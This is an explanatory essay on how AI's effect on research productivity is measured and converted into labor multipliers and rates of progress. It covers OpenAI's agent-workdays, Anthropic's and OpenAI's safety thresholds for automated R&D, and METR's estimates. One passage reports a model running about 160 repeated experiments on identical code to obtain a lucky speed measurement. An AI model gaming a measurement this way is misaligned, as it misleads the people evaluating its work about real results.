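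Comparing model generations avoids the problem of people refusing to work without AI, because everyone gets some. Merali (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, gave 300 professional translators one of 13 models or none, and found that a tenfold increase in a model's training compute raised their speed by 12.3%. A similar experiment on consulting, data analysis and management tasks, also titled *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), found that people took about 8% less time per task with a model released one year later. This is a gain of 1.09x a year, far below the 1.5x implied by METR's survey. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the experiment measured time on set tasks, while METR's respondents estimated the value of all their work.

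Such comparisons also require knowing which model people used. The usage data from the software company that wanted to double its pull requests didn't record this, so researchers couldn't tell when developers had switched to a newer model.

Researchers could also randomize the amount of AI people use. Wu and colleagues varied the cost of asking AI for help, and people asked more often when it was cheaper. A laboratory could give its staff different budgets for running agents, and few would refuse to take part. This would measure the value of a little more AI better than the value of having AI at all, because people presumably give up their least useful requests first. If cutting AI use by 10% lowers output by 1%, removing AI entirely could lower it by much more than 10%.

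Asking people how much money they would accept to give up AI is even easier, but the answers are hard to interpret. The median respondent in METR's survey would have given up 29% of their salary to avoid a month without AI. That figure reflects the value of avoiding a sudden withdrawal, because a month is too short to regain lost skills or hire more staff. The answers also varied widely, with some people willing to pay more than their whole salary. METR didn't know respondents' salaries, so it had Claude estimate them from employer and location.

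Comparing generations on a fixed set of tasks is probably the best of these methods for tracking change from year to year. None of them can replace a group without AI for measuring total uplift, so it may be worth paying for a small trial with such a group every few years to check the estimates.

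## Equivalent added staff: faster workers and more workers

Managers rarely see how their laboratory would perform without AI, but they can ask what they would accept in exchange for it. Greenblatt defines two labor multipliers this way. The serial multiplier is how many times faster a company's staff would have to work for its managers to be just as happy without AI. The parallel multiplier is how many times as many staff the company would need instead.

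Greenblatt's essay for Redwood Research also assumes that the faster staff work as well as before and don't burn out, so at 4x each does four hours of work every hour. It assumes that the added staff have about the same mix of skills as the present staff and already know the company, and that the company considers only productivity, not safety.

The answers to both questions already account for the time spent on supervision, because a company with AI spends some of its staff's time instructing agents and checking their work. But nobody can make either trade, so the answers are judgments. They also concern a whole company, unlike answers to METR's survey question about how many copies of themselves people would need.

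### Why added people are worth less than added speed

Suppose a laboratory has 100 people who each work 40 hours a week. If they all worked twice as fast, they would finish in a week what used to take 8,000 hours of work. Hiring another 100 people at the original speed would also bring the total to 8,000 hours, but the laboratory would probably make less progress. One fast worker can do the work of several slow ones by switching between projects, but the slow workers often can't replace the fast one.

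One reason is that some steps must be done in order. Suppose a project would take one person 40 weeks, including 10 weeks of steps that each depend on the result of the last. A person working 50 times as fast finishes in 0.8 weeks. Fifty people can divide the other 30 weeks of work but not the 10, so they need at least 10.6 weeks, a speedup of at most 3.8x. A laboratory with many projects can put the extra people on other projects, which helps if those are nearly as valuable.

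People also duplicate each other's work. Suppose there are 100 plausible ideas for improving a training method, and each researcher has time to test 10, chosen at random. Ten researchers who don't coordinate will test about 65 different ideas. One researcher working ten times as fast would remember which ideas they had already tried, and so would test all 100.

Coordination can prevent duplication, but it takes time. A team of 10 people has 45 pairs of colleagues who might need to talk to each other, and a team of 57 has 1,596. Companies avoid most of these conversations by dividing people into smaller teams with managers, who have to coordinate with other managers.

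Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of an operating system at IBM, made the best-known version of this argument in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). Brooks's law holds that adding people to a late software project makes it later, because the people already working on it have to train the newcomers and everyone has more colleagues to keep informed.

Greenblatt's question about added staff assumes that the new people already know the company and need no training. A company that actually hired that many people would therefore get less out of them than the parallel multiplier implies, at least in the first months.

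### The parallelization exponent

Forecasters usually combine all of these losses into one number, an exponent p between 0 and 1:

- serial equivalent = (headcount factor)^p
- headcount factor = (serial equivalent)^(1/p)

The headcount factor is the new number of staff divided by the original number. If p is 1, doubling the staff has the same effect as doubling everyone's speed. If p is 0.4, doubling the staff is equivalent to a speedup of 2^0.4, or 1.32x, and having 50 times as many workers is equivalent to a speedup of 50^0.4, or about 5x.

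The example researcher produces 2.0 times as much research with AI as without it. If everyone at a laboratory gained as much from AI as this researcher, the laboratory's serial labor multiplier would be 2.0x. If p is 0.4, the parallel labor multiplier would be 2^(1/0.4) = 2^2.5, or about 5.7x. A laboratory of 100 people with AI would then be as productive as one of about 570 people without it.

| Exponent p | Speed equivalent of 10 times the staff | Speed equivalent of 50 times the staff | Staff equivalent of a 2.0x serial multiplier |
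|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.0x | 3.2x | 10.1x |
| 0.4 | 2.5x | 4.8x | 5.7x |
| 0.5 | 3.2x | 7.1x | 4.0x |
| 0.7 | 5.0x | 15.5x | 2.7x |
| 1 (no penalty) | 10x | 50x | 2.0x |

A company can therefore make the same AI sound more impressive by stating its value in staff. The same 2.0x could be equivalent to 2.7 or 10.1 times the staff, depending on the exponent.

The evidence for any particular value of p is weak. Forecasters who use 0.4 regard it as about the harshest penalty anyone has proposed. They believe it comes from studies of software engineering but don't cite one. Such studies are hard to interpret because companies tend to put more people on harder projects, which makes large teams look slower than they are.

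Economists use a similar exponent in models of growth, where it reflects researchers duplicating each other's work. It is hard to estimate from historical data because the number of researchers has grown while new ideas have become harder to find. Either heavy duplication or a rapid rise in difficulty could explain why progress hasn't kept up with the number of researchers.

The exponent probably isn't constant either. In the example with 100 ideas, ten researchers are worth a 6.5x speedup, which corresponds to a p of 0.81. Fifty researchers would test nearly all of the ideas, which is worth a speedup of just under 10x, so p falls to 0.59. An exponent estimated from teams that doubled in size may therefore be too high for a fiftyfold increase. (This exponent is also separate from the one that converts research labor into research progress.)

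### Reading a multiplier of unknown type

Greenblatt writes that a parallel multiplier of X is "much less useful" than a serial multiplier of X. At a p of 0.4, if the "4×" in Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview were a serial multiplier, it would be equivalent to Anthropic having 4^2.5 = 32 times its staff, whereas if it were a parallel multiplier, it would be equivalent to a speedup of 4^0.4, or 1.74x.

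The second reading is close to Greenblatt's guess of about 1.55x for the serial multiplier. At the same exponent, 1.55x is equivalent to 3.0 times the staff, so someone who thinks AI effectively triples Anthropic's workforce may agree with someone who thinks it makes everyone about 50% faster. Greenblatt's guess for research engineering alone is higher, at about 1.75x, which is equivalent to 4.1 times the engineers.

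Converting to headcount also magnifies the differences between other measures of uplift. The example researcher has an uplift of 1.6x on old tasks, 2.0x in value and 2.5x on new tasks. At a p of 0.4, these would be equivalent to 3.2, 5.7 and 9.9 times the staff. Only the uplift in value fits Greenblatt's question, because the company is choosing between two levels of productivity and doesn't care which tasks produce them.

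### OpenAI's agent-workdays

Companies more often describe AI as equivalent to some amount of labor without asking what they would trade for it. Such a claim is hard to interpret unless the company specifies how skilled the imagined workers are, which tasks they do, and whether the estimate subtracts the time people spend supervising the AI.

OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor specifies none of these. OpenAI divided the running time of its research agents by its staff's working time, counting eight hours as a workday. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, the count includes subagents, which other agents launch. The ratio equals 24.8 hours of agent time per human workday, or roughly one agent running day and night for each person at work.

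News reports have described this running time as output. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, wrote that the company's agents produce "more than three days of research output" for each day its researchers work. OpenAI's wording, "3.1 agent-workdays of effort", is easy to misread this way, but it doesn't mean that agents do three times as much research as people.

The two can differ widely, as in the earlier example of a developer with four agents. The developer finishes 8 tasks a day, each of which takes 3 hours of agent time, for a total of 24 agent-hours. That is 3.0 agent-workdays per human workday, almost the same as OpenAI's ratio. Yet the developer finishes only twice as many tasks as by hand, and spends 6 hours a day on instructions and checking.

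Better agents can lower the ratio. If the agents needed 1.5 hours per task instead of 3, the developer could finish the same 8 tasks with 1.5 agent-workdays. The ratio would halve even though productivity had not fallen. Conversely, an agent that spends all night on a failed approach adds to the total agent-workdays.

Suppose an agent-workday were worth a day of a typical researcher's work and supervision took no time. OpenAI would then have 4.1 times as much research labor as its staff provide alone. That would make research 1.8 times as fast if p is 0.4, and 2.7 times as fast if p is 0.7. These speedups are not upper limits, because an agent can do some tasks much faster than a person. They show only that, even under these generous assumptions, a ratio of 3.1 wouldn't mean research moves three or four times as fast. OpenAI itself expects that the overall pace of progress likely won't rise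 as fast as measures like this one.

Individual use also varies widely around the average. In mid-August 2026, the median researcher used more than $600 of agent time a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. A small group probably accounts for much of the running time. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure, so the ratio would differ for a narrower group.

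It is also out of date. Total agent running time was still below total human working time before June 2026. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson estimated the recent growth of agent use from the value of that use at customer prices. If running time had kept doubling every month after mid-August, the ratio of agent running time to human working time would have passed 12 by mid-October. Research output is very unlikely to have quadrupled over the same two months.

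Some of the added running time presumably goes to work that OpenAI would never have hired people to do. OpenAI's essay for businesses, *The work now within reach*, repeats the 3.1 figure in a passage about how more capable AI makes more work worth doing. If agents mostly do this extra work, replacing their running time would take many more staff than making OpenAI equally productive without them.

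In November 2026, a follow-up report from OpenAI also covered agent use relative to the cost of human labor. A cost ratio puts agents and people in the same unit, but it still measures input. If a company spends $600 a day on agents for a researcher, and spends its money sensibly, it expects the agents to add at least $600 of value, though they could add far more. OpenAI's own cost is presumably lower than the price it charges customers.

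Anthropic has published a count of its agents rather than their running time. *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现*, a Chinese news report by 杨, puts the count at about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at the same time in August 2026. These agents should not be treated as 30,000 extra employees, because they depended on the existing staff, whereas new employees could have supervised each other. Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development work that month, meaning people gave high-level instructions and supervised while Claude did most of the work. None of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous.

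### A 100-person company doing the work of 1,000

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic writes that AI increasingly lets a company of 100 people match the work of one with 1,000, because each employee will have a pyramid of agents working under them. This claim is part of a scenario in which AI stops improving and today's abilities spread through the economy. Anthropic doesn't derive the factor of 10 from data in that passage, so the claim is better read as a prediction than a measurement.

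If 10x refers to headcount, it is a parallel labor multiplier, equivalent to a serial multiplier of 2.5x when p is 0.4 and 5.0x when p is 0.7. A reader who takes it to mean that each person works ten times as fast overestimates the gain by a factor of 2 to 4.

The claim partly accounts for supervision, because the 100 employees direct the agents and the comparison covers everything the company does. It is less clear about the skill level of the added staff. Managers, recruiters and support staff make up a larger share of a 1,000-person company than of a 100-person one, and some of them are needed only because the company is large. A small company with agents could match the larger company's products without doing all of its work, so the factor of 10 might be easier to reach than if the added staff were all engineers.

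The tasks matter too, because answering customers' questions is easy to divide among many agents, while deciding what product to build is not. A company could handle ten times as many customers with the same staff and still take just as long to design its next product.

Anthropic goes much further in its scenario of AI development with compounding efficiency gains, where 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or 100,000. These headcount factors of 100 and 1,000 would give speedups of about 6x and 16x if p is 0.4, and about 25x and 126x if p is 0.7. With factors this large, the speedup depends heavily on the exponent p, which nobody has measured at such a scale.

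### Amazon's 4,500 developer-years

An older example shows how companies arrive at such totals for a single kind of task. In August 2024, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, wrote that the company's AI coding assistant had saved the equivalent of 4,500 developer-years by upgrading old software to a newer version of the programming language Java. He said an upgrade typically took 50 developer-days by hand and now took a few hours.

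Jassy didn't publish the calculation, but the total looks like a standard time per upgrade multiplied by the number of upgrades. At 250 working days a year, 4,500 developer-years is 1,125,000 days, or 22,500 upgrades at 50 days each. If the typical upgrade took 25 days instead of 50, the saving would be half as large.

The number of developers this replaces depends on the period, since 4,500 developer-years of work takes 4,500 people one year or 9,000 people six months. Otherwise, converting the total into a number of staff is safer here than in research. Teams can upgrade their programs without waiting for each other, so the exponent p should be close to 1.

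The claim is clear about the tasks and roughly clear about the skill level, since the 50 days refer to Amazon's own developers. It is less clear about supervision, because the few remaining hours may not include all the time developers spent reviewing and testing the new code.

The more serious problem is that Amazon might not otherwise have done all the upgrades by hand. If it would have left many old programs alone, the 4,500 years are partly time that nobody was going to spend, like the four years that an Anthropic engineer estimated for Claude's 800 bug fixes. The figure also doesn't measure any effect on Amazon's other software work. A company would get much less value from 4,500 developers who can only upgrade Java programs than from 4,500 who can do anything its current developers do.

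### Safety thresholds and milestones stated in staff

AI companies also use staff equivalents to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which abilities would make a model dangerous and how the company must respond. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches the "High" level for AI self-improvement if its impact, measured against a 2024 baseline for the same researchers, is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant". OpenAI announced a rewrite of its safety rules in August 2026, so this wording may no longer apply.

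The threshold is more specific than most claims about added staff because it includes a skill level, a ratio of one assistant per researcher, and a baseline year. The baseline excludes whatever AI already added in 2024, so the total uplift at the threshold would be somewhat higher. But the threshold leaves unspecified how much of the researcher's time the assistant would take up.

An assistant could be worth as much to the example researcher as AI is. Suppose the assistant codes for 40 hours a week at the researcher's old speed, and the researcher spends all 40 hours on other work. Code and other work both double, so the uplift under the Cobb-Douglas formula is 2.0x. If instructing the assistant and checking their code takes the researcher 8 hours a week, other work grows only 1.6-fold, and the uplift is √(2 × 1.6) = 1.79x.

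A whole laboratory would gain less, because the calculation for a single researcher ignores duplication and coordination across the laboratory. Giving every researcher one assistant doubles the headcount, which is worth a speedup of 1.32x at a p of 0.4 and 1.62x at 0.7. The exponent of 0.4 may be too low here, since an assistant who works for only one person probably duplicates less work than an independent researcher would. Even so, people who agree on the wording could reasonably place the threshold anywhere from about 1.3x to 2x.

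The framework's next level, "Critical", avoids some of this ambiguity by including a measure of time. A model can reach it by bringing about a generational improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeping up that pace for several months. This criterion measures progress directly, so applying it doesn't require converting staff into speed.

OpenAI also names its milestones after jobs. By its own measurements, it had reached the goal of an "automated research intern" by September 2026, which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

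A job title such as "intern" describes what one copy of a system can do, not how much labor the system adds. OpenAI could run one automated intern or many thousands, depending on how many chips it uses for them. A thousand interns would be of limited use to a laboratory with 100 researchers, because each researcher would have to find well-defined tasks for ten of them and check the results.

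## From a labor multiplier to the rate of algorithmic progress

If everyone at a laboratory gained as much from AI as the example researcher, the laboratory's serial labor multiplier would be 2.0x. Its algorithms would improve less than twice as fast, because the faster staff would still share the same chips for their experiments. Overall progress in its models would speed up even less, because part of that progress comes from larger training runs. Under one set of assumptions, a 2.0x labor multiplier produces multipliers of 1.46x for algorithmic progress and 1.31x for overall progress.

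### Research effort from labor and compute

Greenblatt's essay for Redwood Research combines labor with the compute available for experiments:

- research effort = labor^0.55 × compute^0.45

Each input is relative to its level without AI, and labor means the serial labor multiplier. This is the Cobb-Douglas form again, with labor and compute in place of code and other work. The exponents add up to 1, so doubling both inputs doubles research effort. If compute stays the same, a labor multiplier of 2.0x multiplies research effort by 2^0.55 = 1.46, and a labor multiplier of 4x multiplies it by about 2.15.

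Greenblatt chose the exponents by judgment rather than measurement, and also finds labor exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. He trusts the formula only when neither input changes by more than about 30x.

The Cobb-Douglas form sets no limit on what faster staff could achieve with a fixed number of chips. That is hard to believe at the extreme, since even people who thought infinitely fast would have to wait for their experiments to finish. The CES form with an elasticity below 1 does have a limit:

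- research effort = (0.55 × labor^ρ + 0.45 × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here σ measures how easily labor substitutes for compute, not how easily code substitutes for other work. For small changes, the formula gives almost the same results as Greenblatt's. If compute is fixed, research effort can't exceed 0.45^(−σ/(1 − σ)), however fast the staff become.

| Elasticity between labor and compute | Labor 2x | Labor 4x | Labor 40x | Ceiling |
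|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.38x | 1.70x | 2.16x | 2.22x |
| 0.7 | 1.43x | 1.93x | 3.8x | 6.4x |
| 0.8 | 1.44x | 2.02x | 5.0x | 24x |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 1.46x | 2.14x | 7.6x | None |

At a multiplier of 2x, the elasticity hardly matters. We can therefore learn little about whether there is a ceiling by measuring today's gains, even though a ceiling would largely determine what happens at 40x. Greenblatt thinks the truth is closer to Cobb-Douglas.

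### Effective compute and overall progress

Effective compute is the computing power a company would need to train a model as capable as its present one using the algorithms of a fixed earlier date:

- effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

Forecasters use effective compute as a single scale for progress. In the AI Futures Project's model, for example, an Automated Coder arrives at a certain amount of effective compute, and the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* estimates that amount partly from coding uplift.

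Because the two factors multiply, their logarithms add, and so do their growth rates. Suppose training compute triples each year and algorithms become 9 times as efficient. Effective compute then grows 27-fold a year. Since 9 is 3², algorithms account for two thirds of this growth on a logarithmic scale and training compute for one third. These are also Greenblatt's weights, so:

- overall progress multiplier = 2/3 × algorithmic multiplier + 1/3

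The final 1/3 is the contribution of larger training runs, which the formula assumes AI doesn't speed up. For the example laboratory, the result is 2/3 × 1.46 + 1/3 = 1.31x. Algorithms would become about 25 times as efficient in a year (9^1.46) instead of 9 times, and effective compute would grow about 75-fold instead of 27-fold. The laboratory would reach 27-fold growth in a little over nine months. A progress multiplier of 2x would mean two years' worth of growth in one year, which is far more than twice the usual effective compute.

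The labor exponent changes the results considerably:

| Labor exponent | Algorithmic progress, labor 2.0x | Overall progress, labor 2.0x | Algorithmic progress, labor 4x | Overall progress, labor 4x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.23x | 1.15x | 1.52x | 1.34x |
| 0.55 | 1.46x | 1.31x | 2.14x | 1.76x |
| 0.7 | 1.62x | 1.42x | 2.64x | 2.09x |

Greenblatt rounds the middle row's figures for 4x faster labor to 2.15x and 1.75x. Overall progress is above 2x in one of the other two rows and below 2x in the other, so people who agree that labor is 4 times as fast can still disagree about whether progress has doubled.

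### Immediate and lasting acceleration

Greenblatt's formula gives the immediate effect of a rise in research effort. Over time, the effect may fade, because researchers find the easier improvements first and each further gain takes more work. Economists describe this with semi-endogenous growth models, in which:

- rate of progress = constant × research effort / difficulty of finding new ideas

Further improvements become more difficult to find as algorithms improve. If research effort grows steadily, progress settles at a pace where difficulty grows as fast as effort. A laboratory then needs ever more effort to keep progressing at the same rate.

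A one-time rise in effort speeds up progress at first. But faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, so difficulty rises faster until it catches up with the higher level of effort. The rate of progress then returns to where it was.

How quickly this happens depends on how fast effort was already growing. Kwa puts growth in compute at 3x a year, which raises research effort by 3^0.45, or about 1.64x, a year. Suppose this is the only source of growth and progress was steady before AI. If AI then multiplies research effort by m once and for all, the multiplier on algorithmic progress after t years is:

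- m / (m − (m − 1) × 1.64^(−t))

| Years since the rise | Labor multiplier 2.0x | Labor multiplier 4x |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.46x | 2.14x |
| 1 | 1.24x | 1.48x |
| 2 | 1.13x | 1.25x |
| 3 | 1.08x | 1.14x |
| 5 | 1.03x | 1.05x |

The laboratory's algorithms end up permanently ahead of where they would otherwise have been. The lead equals the time effort would have taken to grow by a factor of m on its own, which is about 9 months for the example laboratory and about a year and a half for one with a 4x multiplier.

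The acceleration lasts only if the labor multiplier keeps growing. Under the same assumptions, permanently doubling the rate of algorithmic progress would require the multiplier to grow by about 2.5x every year. That is possible if better algorithms produce AI systems that are better at research and so find the next improvements sooner. Whether this feedback is strong enough to outweigh the rising difficulty of finding improvements is one of the main disagreements about how fast AI could develop once it automates research.

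### How much labor would double progress

Four estimates of the labor multiplier that would double the rate of progress differ by a factor of more than ten:

| Estimate | Labor multiplier needed | What doubles | Single exponent that gives 2x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa | 3.5x | Algorithmic progress | 0.55 |
| Greenblatt | 5.3x | Overall progress | 0.42 |
| AI Futures Project, according to Greenblatt | About 8x | Overall progress | 0.33 |
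| Anthropic, April 2026 | Roughly 40x | Overall progress | 0.19 |

The first two are consistent. Kwa uses Greenblatt's formula for research and development, in which a labor multiplier of 3.5x doubles the rate of algorithmic progress (3.5^0.55 ≈ 2). For overall progress to double, algorithmic progress has to be 2.5 times as fast, because training runs grow no faster than before. That takes a labor multiplier of 2.5^(1/0.55), or about 5.3x.

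Greenblatt describes this calculation as a simplified version of the AI Futures Project's model with somewhat different constants, so the gap between 5.3x and 8x comes at least partly from those constants. If algorithms still accounted for two thirds of progress, 8x would correspond to a labor exponent of 0.44.

The 40x figure follows from two statements in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Staff reported an uplift of about 4x, and Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take an uplift "roughly an order of magnitude larger". If progress scales as uplift raised to a fixed exponent, that exponent is ln 2/ln 40, or 0.19, and a 4x uplift would speed up overall progress by only 1.3x. Giving algorithms a weight of two thirds in overall progress raises the labor exponent to 0.25, which is still below Greenblatt's plausible range.

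Greenblatt thinks that a 40x serial labor multiplier would do far more than double progress. The Cobb-Douglas formula gives 5.4x, though 40x is outside the range where Greenblatt trusts it. But Anthropic hasn't published its method, and several assumptions could bring the two estimates closer together:

- **A ceiling from limited compute.** With the CES form and an elasticity of about 0.55, a 40x labor multiplier doubles overall progress. In that case, 4x would already give about 1.5x instead of 1.3x.
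- **Progress over a whole year.** Anthropic describes its threshold as compressing two years of progress into one. If the labor multiplier rises once and the effect then fades as in the table above, fitting two years of overall progress into the next year takes a multiplier of 11x, not 5.3x. Needing 40x would imply a labor exponent of 0.36, which is within Greenblatt's range.
- **Another kind of uplift.** If 40x were a parallel labor multiplier, it would be equivalent to a serial multiplier of 4.4x at a parallelization exponent of 0.4. Greenblatt's formula would then give 1.8x overall.
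- **Inflated answers.** Staff may report far more uplift than they get. Greenblatt accepts that progress might double only once answers to a survey that mostly captures "vibes" reach 40x.

The gap between 5.3x and 40x therefore doesn't reliably show how much Greenblatt and Anthropic disagree. It could come mostly from different definitions, or from a real disagreement about how much compute limits research. Greenblatt asks Anthropic to publish its model or let outsiders review it privately.

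### Anthropic's case for less than 2x

Anthropic's estimate matters because of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when a model's abilities call for stronger safeguards. According to Anthropic, a model reaches the threshold for automated research if it can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if automation dramatically accelerates AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. Only acceleration caused by AI counts, not acceleration from hiring more people or buying more chips, because the policy is meant to detect the early stages of AI speeding up its own development.

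To look for acceleration, Anthropic adapted the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. A statistical method estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model on a common scale, even if no model has been run on every benchmark. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, many of them internal.

Anthropic then fitted two straight lines to the scores of its best models over time, one before a chosen breakpoint and one after. The later line was 1.86 to 4.3 times as steep, depending on which of three earlier models marked the breakpoint. The trend contains few models, and few benchmarks are hard enough to score Mythos Preview precisely. The ratio of slopes equals a progress multiplier only if each point on the index represents the same amount of progress.

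The range starts just below 2x and extends well above it, but Anthropic gave four reasons not to attribute a doubling to AI:

- It traced the gains to specific advances by human researchers. The people involved said in interviews that they had no significant help from the AI available at the time.
- The slope reflects work done before Mythos Preview existed, so it can't show what Mythos Preview itself contributes to later models.
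- Productivity gains on individual tasks don't carry over fully into progress. Anthropic estimated that the 4x uplift amounted to less than 2x overall.
- Early reports that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions shrank on closer inspection. In some cases it had reliably carried out an approach that a human had specified.

Anthropic considers the first reason its most direct evidence, but published few details because the research is sensitive. Greenblatt objects to the second, arguing that the delay is not reassuring because if weaker models had caused a large acceleration, a stronger one should cause an even larger one. This objection is sound, but it matters only if AI did cause the bend, and according to the first reason it did not.

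Anthropic based its decision mainly on a judgment from daily use that Mythos Preview was not close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones, rather than on any of these four arguments. In one example, the model was optimizing a program's speed and ran about 160 more experiments, mostly repeating identical code to get a lucky measurement. In a survey of 18 staff, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it.

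However, AI's inability to replace researchers is weak evidence against a doubling, because AI could greatly speed up a research team while still depending on it. Anthropic considered this unlikely unless AI had very broad abilities or extreme ones in a few core areas. In a May 2026 review, METR (2026) had criticized the argument in Anthropic's previous risk report, from February, for missing the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it. METR also thought the report's survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

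Kwa worries that the threshold may come too late. By Kwa's calculation, AI would have to make researchers about 3.5 times as productive to double the rate of research, which basically requires automating more than 90% of coding. Greenblatt's formula gives an even higher requirement for overall progress. Compute could grow a lot in the meantime without counting toward the threshold. If compute grew 8-fold over two years while the labor multiplier reached 3.5x, research effort would be 8^0.45 × 3.5^0.55 = 5.1 times as high. Kwa describes this as progress being 5.1 times as fast, but new ideas would also get harder to find, which would absorb some of the extra effort.

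### Later estimates for Anthropic

By August 2026, Anthropic was less certain that its research speedup from AI was below 2x. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company wrote in a public report that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A private version of the report gave a central estimate just under 2x. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a true figure above 2x plausible. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97x.

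METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR also made its own estimate that Anthropic was likely improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3x or 3x. On Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5x to 2.8x.

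Including models from all developers lowers the ratio to 1.4x. METR says this may be because earlier scores understated the ability of Anthropic's models, which would make the later rise look too steep, or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than other companies do.

METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. According to Lorica, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. METR thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025, which fits Anthropic's account of the advances behind Mythos Preview.

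Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project derived their 1.7x from these figures. The result depends slightly on how the 80% is applied to a doubling. Taking 80% of the extra speed gives 1.8x, while taking 80% on a logarithmic scale gives 2^0.8, or 1.74x. The logarithmic method converts METR's range of 1.3x to 3x into 1.2x to 2.4x.

By Greenblatt's formula, a labor multiplier of 1.7x would speed up overall progress by only 1.23x. If AI affected progress only by speeding up labor, an overall speedup of 1.7x would require a labor multiplier of 3.7x. METR's range of 1.2x to 2.4x would require anything from about 1.7x to 8x, so its estimate doesn't narrow down the labor multiplier much. With an exponent of 0.19, as in the simplest reading of Anthropic's April statement, an overall speedup of 1.7x would require a labor multiplier of 17x. This suggests that the exponent is too low, that AI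 also contributes to progress in other ways, or that METR's estimate is too high.

The estimate surprised the forecasters. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model-based forecast had given less than a 4% chance that progress would be at least 1.7 times as fast by November 2026. They now all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. A Superhuman AI Researcher is roughly an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

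Several methods give similar dates. Extending the recent trend in research taste (skill at choosing and interpreting experiments) as a straight line gives July or September 2027. Extrapolating staff reports of uplift gives mid-2028. When the forecasters kept only the runs of their full model that matched an acceleration of 1.7x in November, the median was February 2027. Requiring the runs to match 1.2x in May as well made the forecast later, because acceleration in those runs grew more slowly than in a typical run. These methods share some inputs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. METR's report was the largest single influence on the new forecasts, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence behind it.

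### Slow corporations and compute bottlenecks

All of these calculations are for labor multipliers of 40x or less. Full automation of research might provide a much larger multiplier, in which case the results depend mainly on whether limited compute imposes a ceiling. Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, approach this question by imagining three companies with the same total compute:

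| | Time to do research | Staff | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlowCorp | 1 week | 800 | No one above today's median |
| NormalCorp | 1 year | 4,000 | Like a future leading AI company |
| AutomatedCorp | 50 years | 200,000 | Everyone world-class |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers match the best humans and work 50 times as fast, so they do 50 years of work in one calendar year. SlowCorp is the reverse, a company whose people get only a week's work done in a year.

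Greenblatt and Lifland expect SlowCorp to make at most about a tenth as much algorithmic progress as NormalCorp. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is about as large as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, so it should increase progress at least tenfold, and their best guess is 20x. To allow for the declining value of extra staff, they make NormalCorp's workforce only 5 times as large as SlowCorp's, but AutomatedCorp's 50 times as large as NormalCorp's.

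The two formulas for research effort disagree sharply about these companies. Greenblatt and Lifland's adjustment for staff amounts to parallelization exponents of 0.7 for the first step and 0.3 for the second. Leaving skill aside, NormalCorp then has 154 times as much serial-equivalent labor as SlowCorp, and AutomatedCorp has 162 times as much as NormalCorp:

| | SlowCorp compared with NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp compared with NormalCorp |
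|---|---|---|
| Cobb-Douglas, labor exponent 0.55 | 16 times slower | 16 times faster |
| CES, elasticity 0.5 | 85 times slower | 2.2 times faster |

The thought experiment shows that people who believe in a compute bottleneck also have to believe that slower staff would be disastrous, that faster staff would hardly help, and that today's companies happen to be near the threshold between the two. The CES answers are consistent with each other, so the thought experiment doesn't refute the bottleneck view.

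Such a coincidence could arise because companies balance their spending on staff and chips, so they shouldn't have far more of either than they need. Greenblatt and Lifland compare this to growing wheat with land and water, where losing 99% of the water would ruin the harvest but having 100 times as much would add little.

They doubt that this makes a big difference. The compute used in AI research has grown by a factor of more than 10 million since AlexNet, an influential image-recognition model from 2012, so research evidently works with very different amounts of compute. Companies also can't pay for employees who think several times as fast, so nobody chose today's speed of human thought. But experiments at the scale of the best models need far more compute than they did in 2012, so this history is weaker evidence about whether compute is scarce now.

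Even a 20x acceleration might not last. Greenblatt and Lifland find it somewhat hard to imagine getting less than the equivalent of three years of overall progress in the first year. This lower bound is much less than 20 years partly because they allow for new ideas becoming harder to find. Similarly, in the fading model above, a one-time rise to 20x would produce about 5.3 years of algorithmic progress in the first year, or 3.9 years of overall progress, if the AI researchers didn't improve further during that time.

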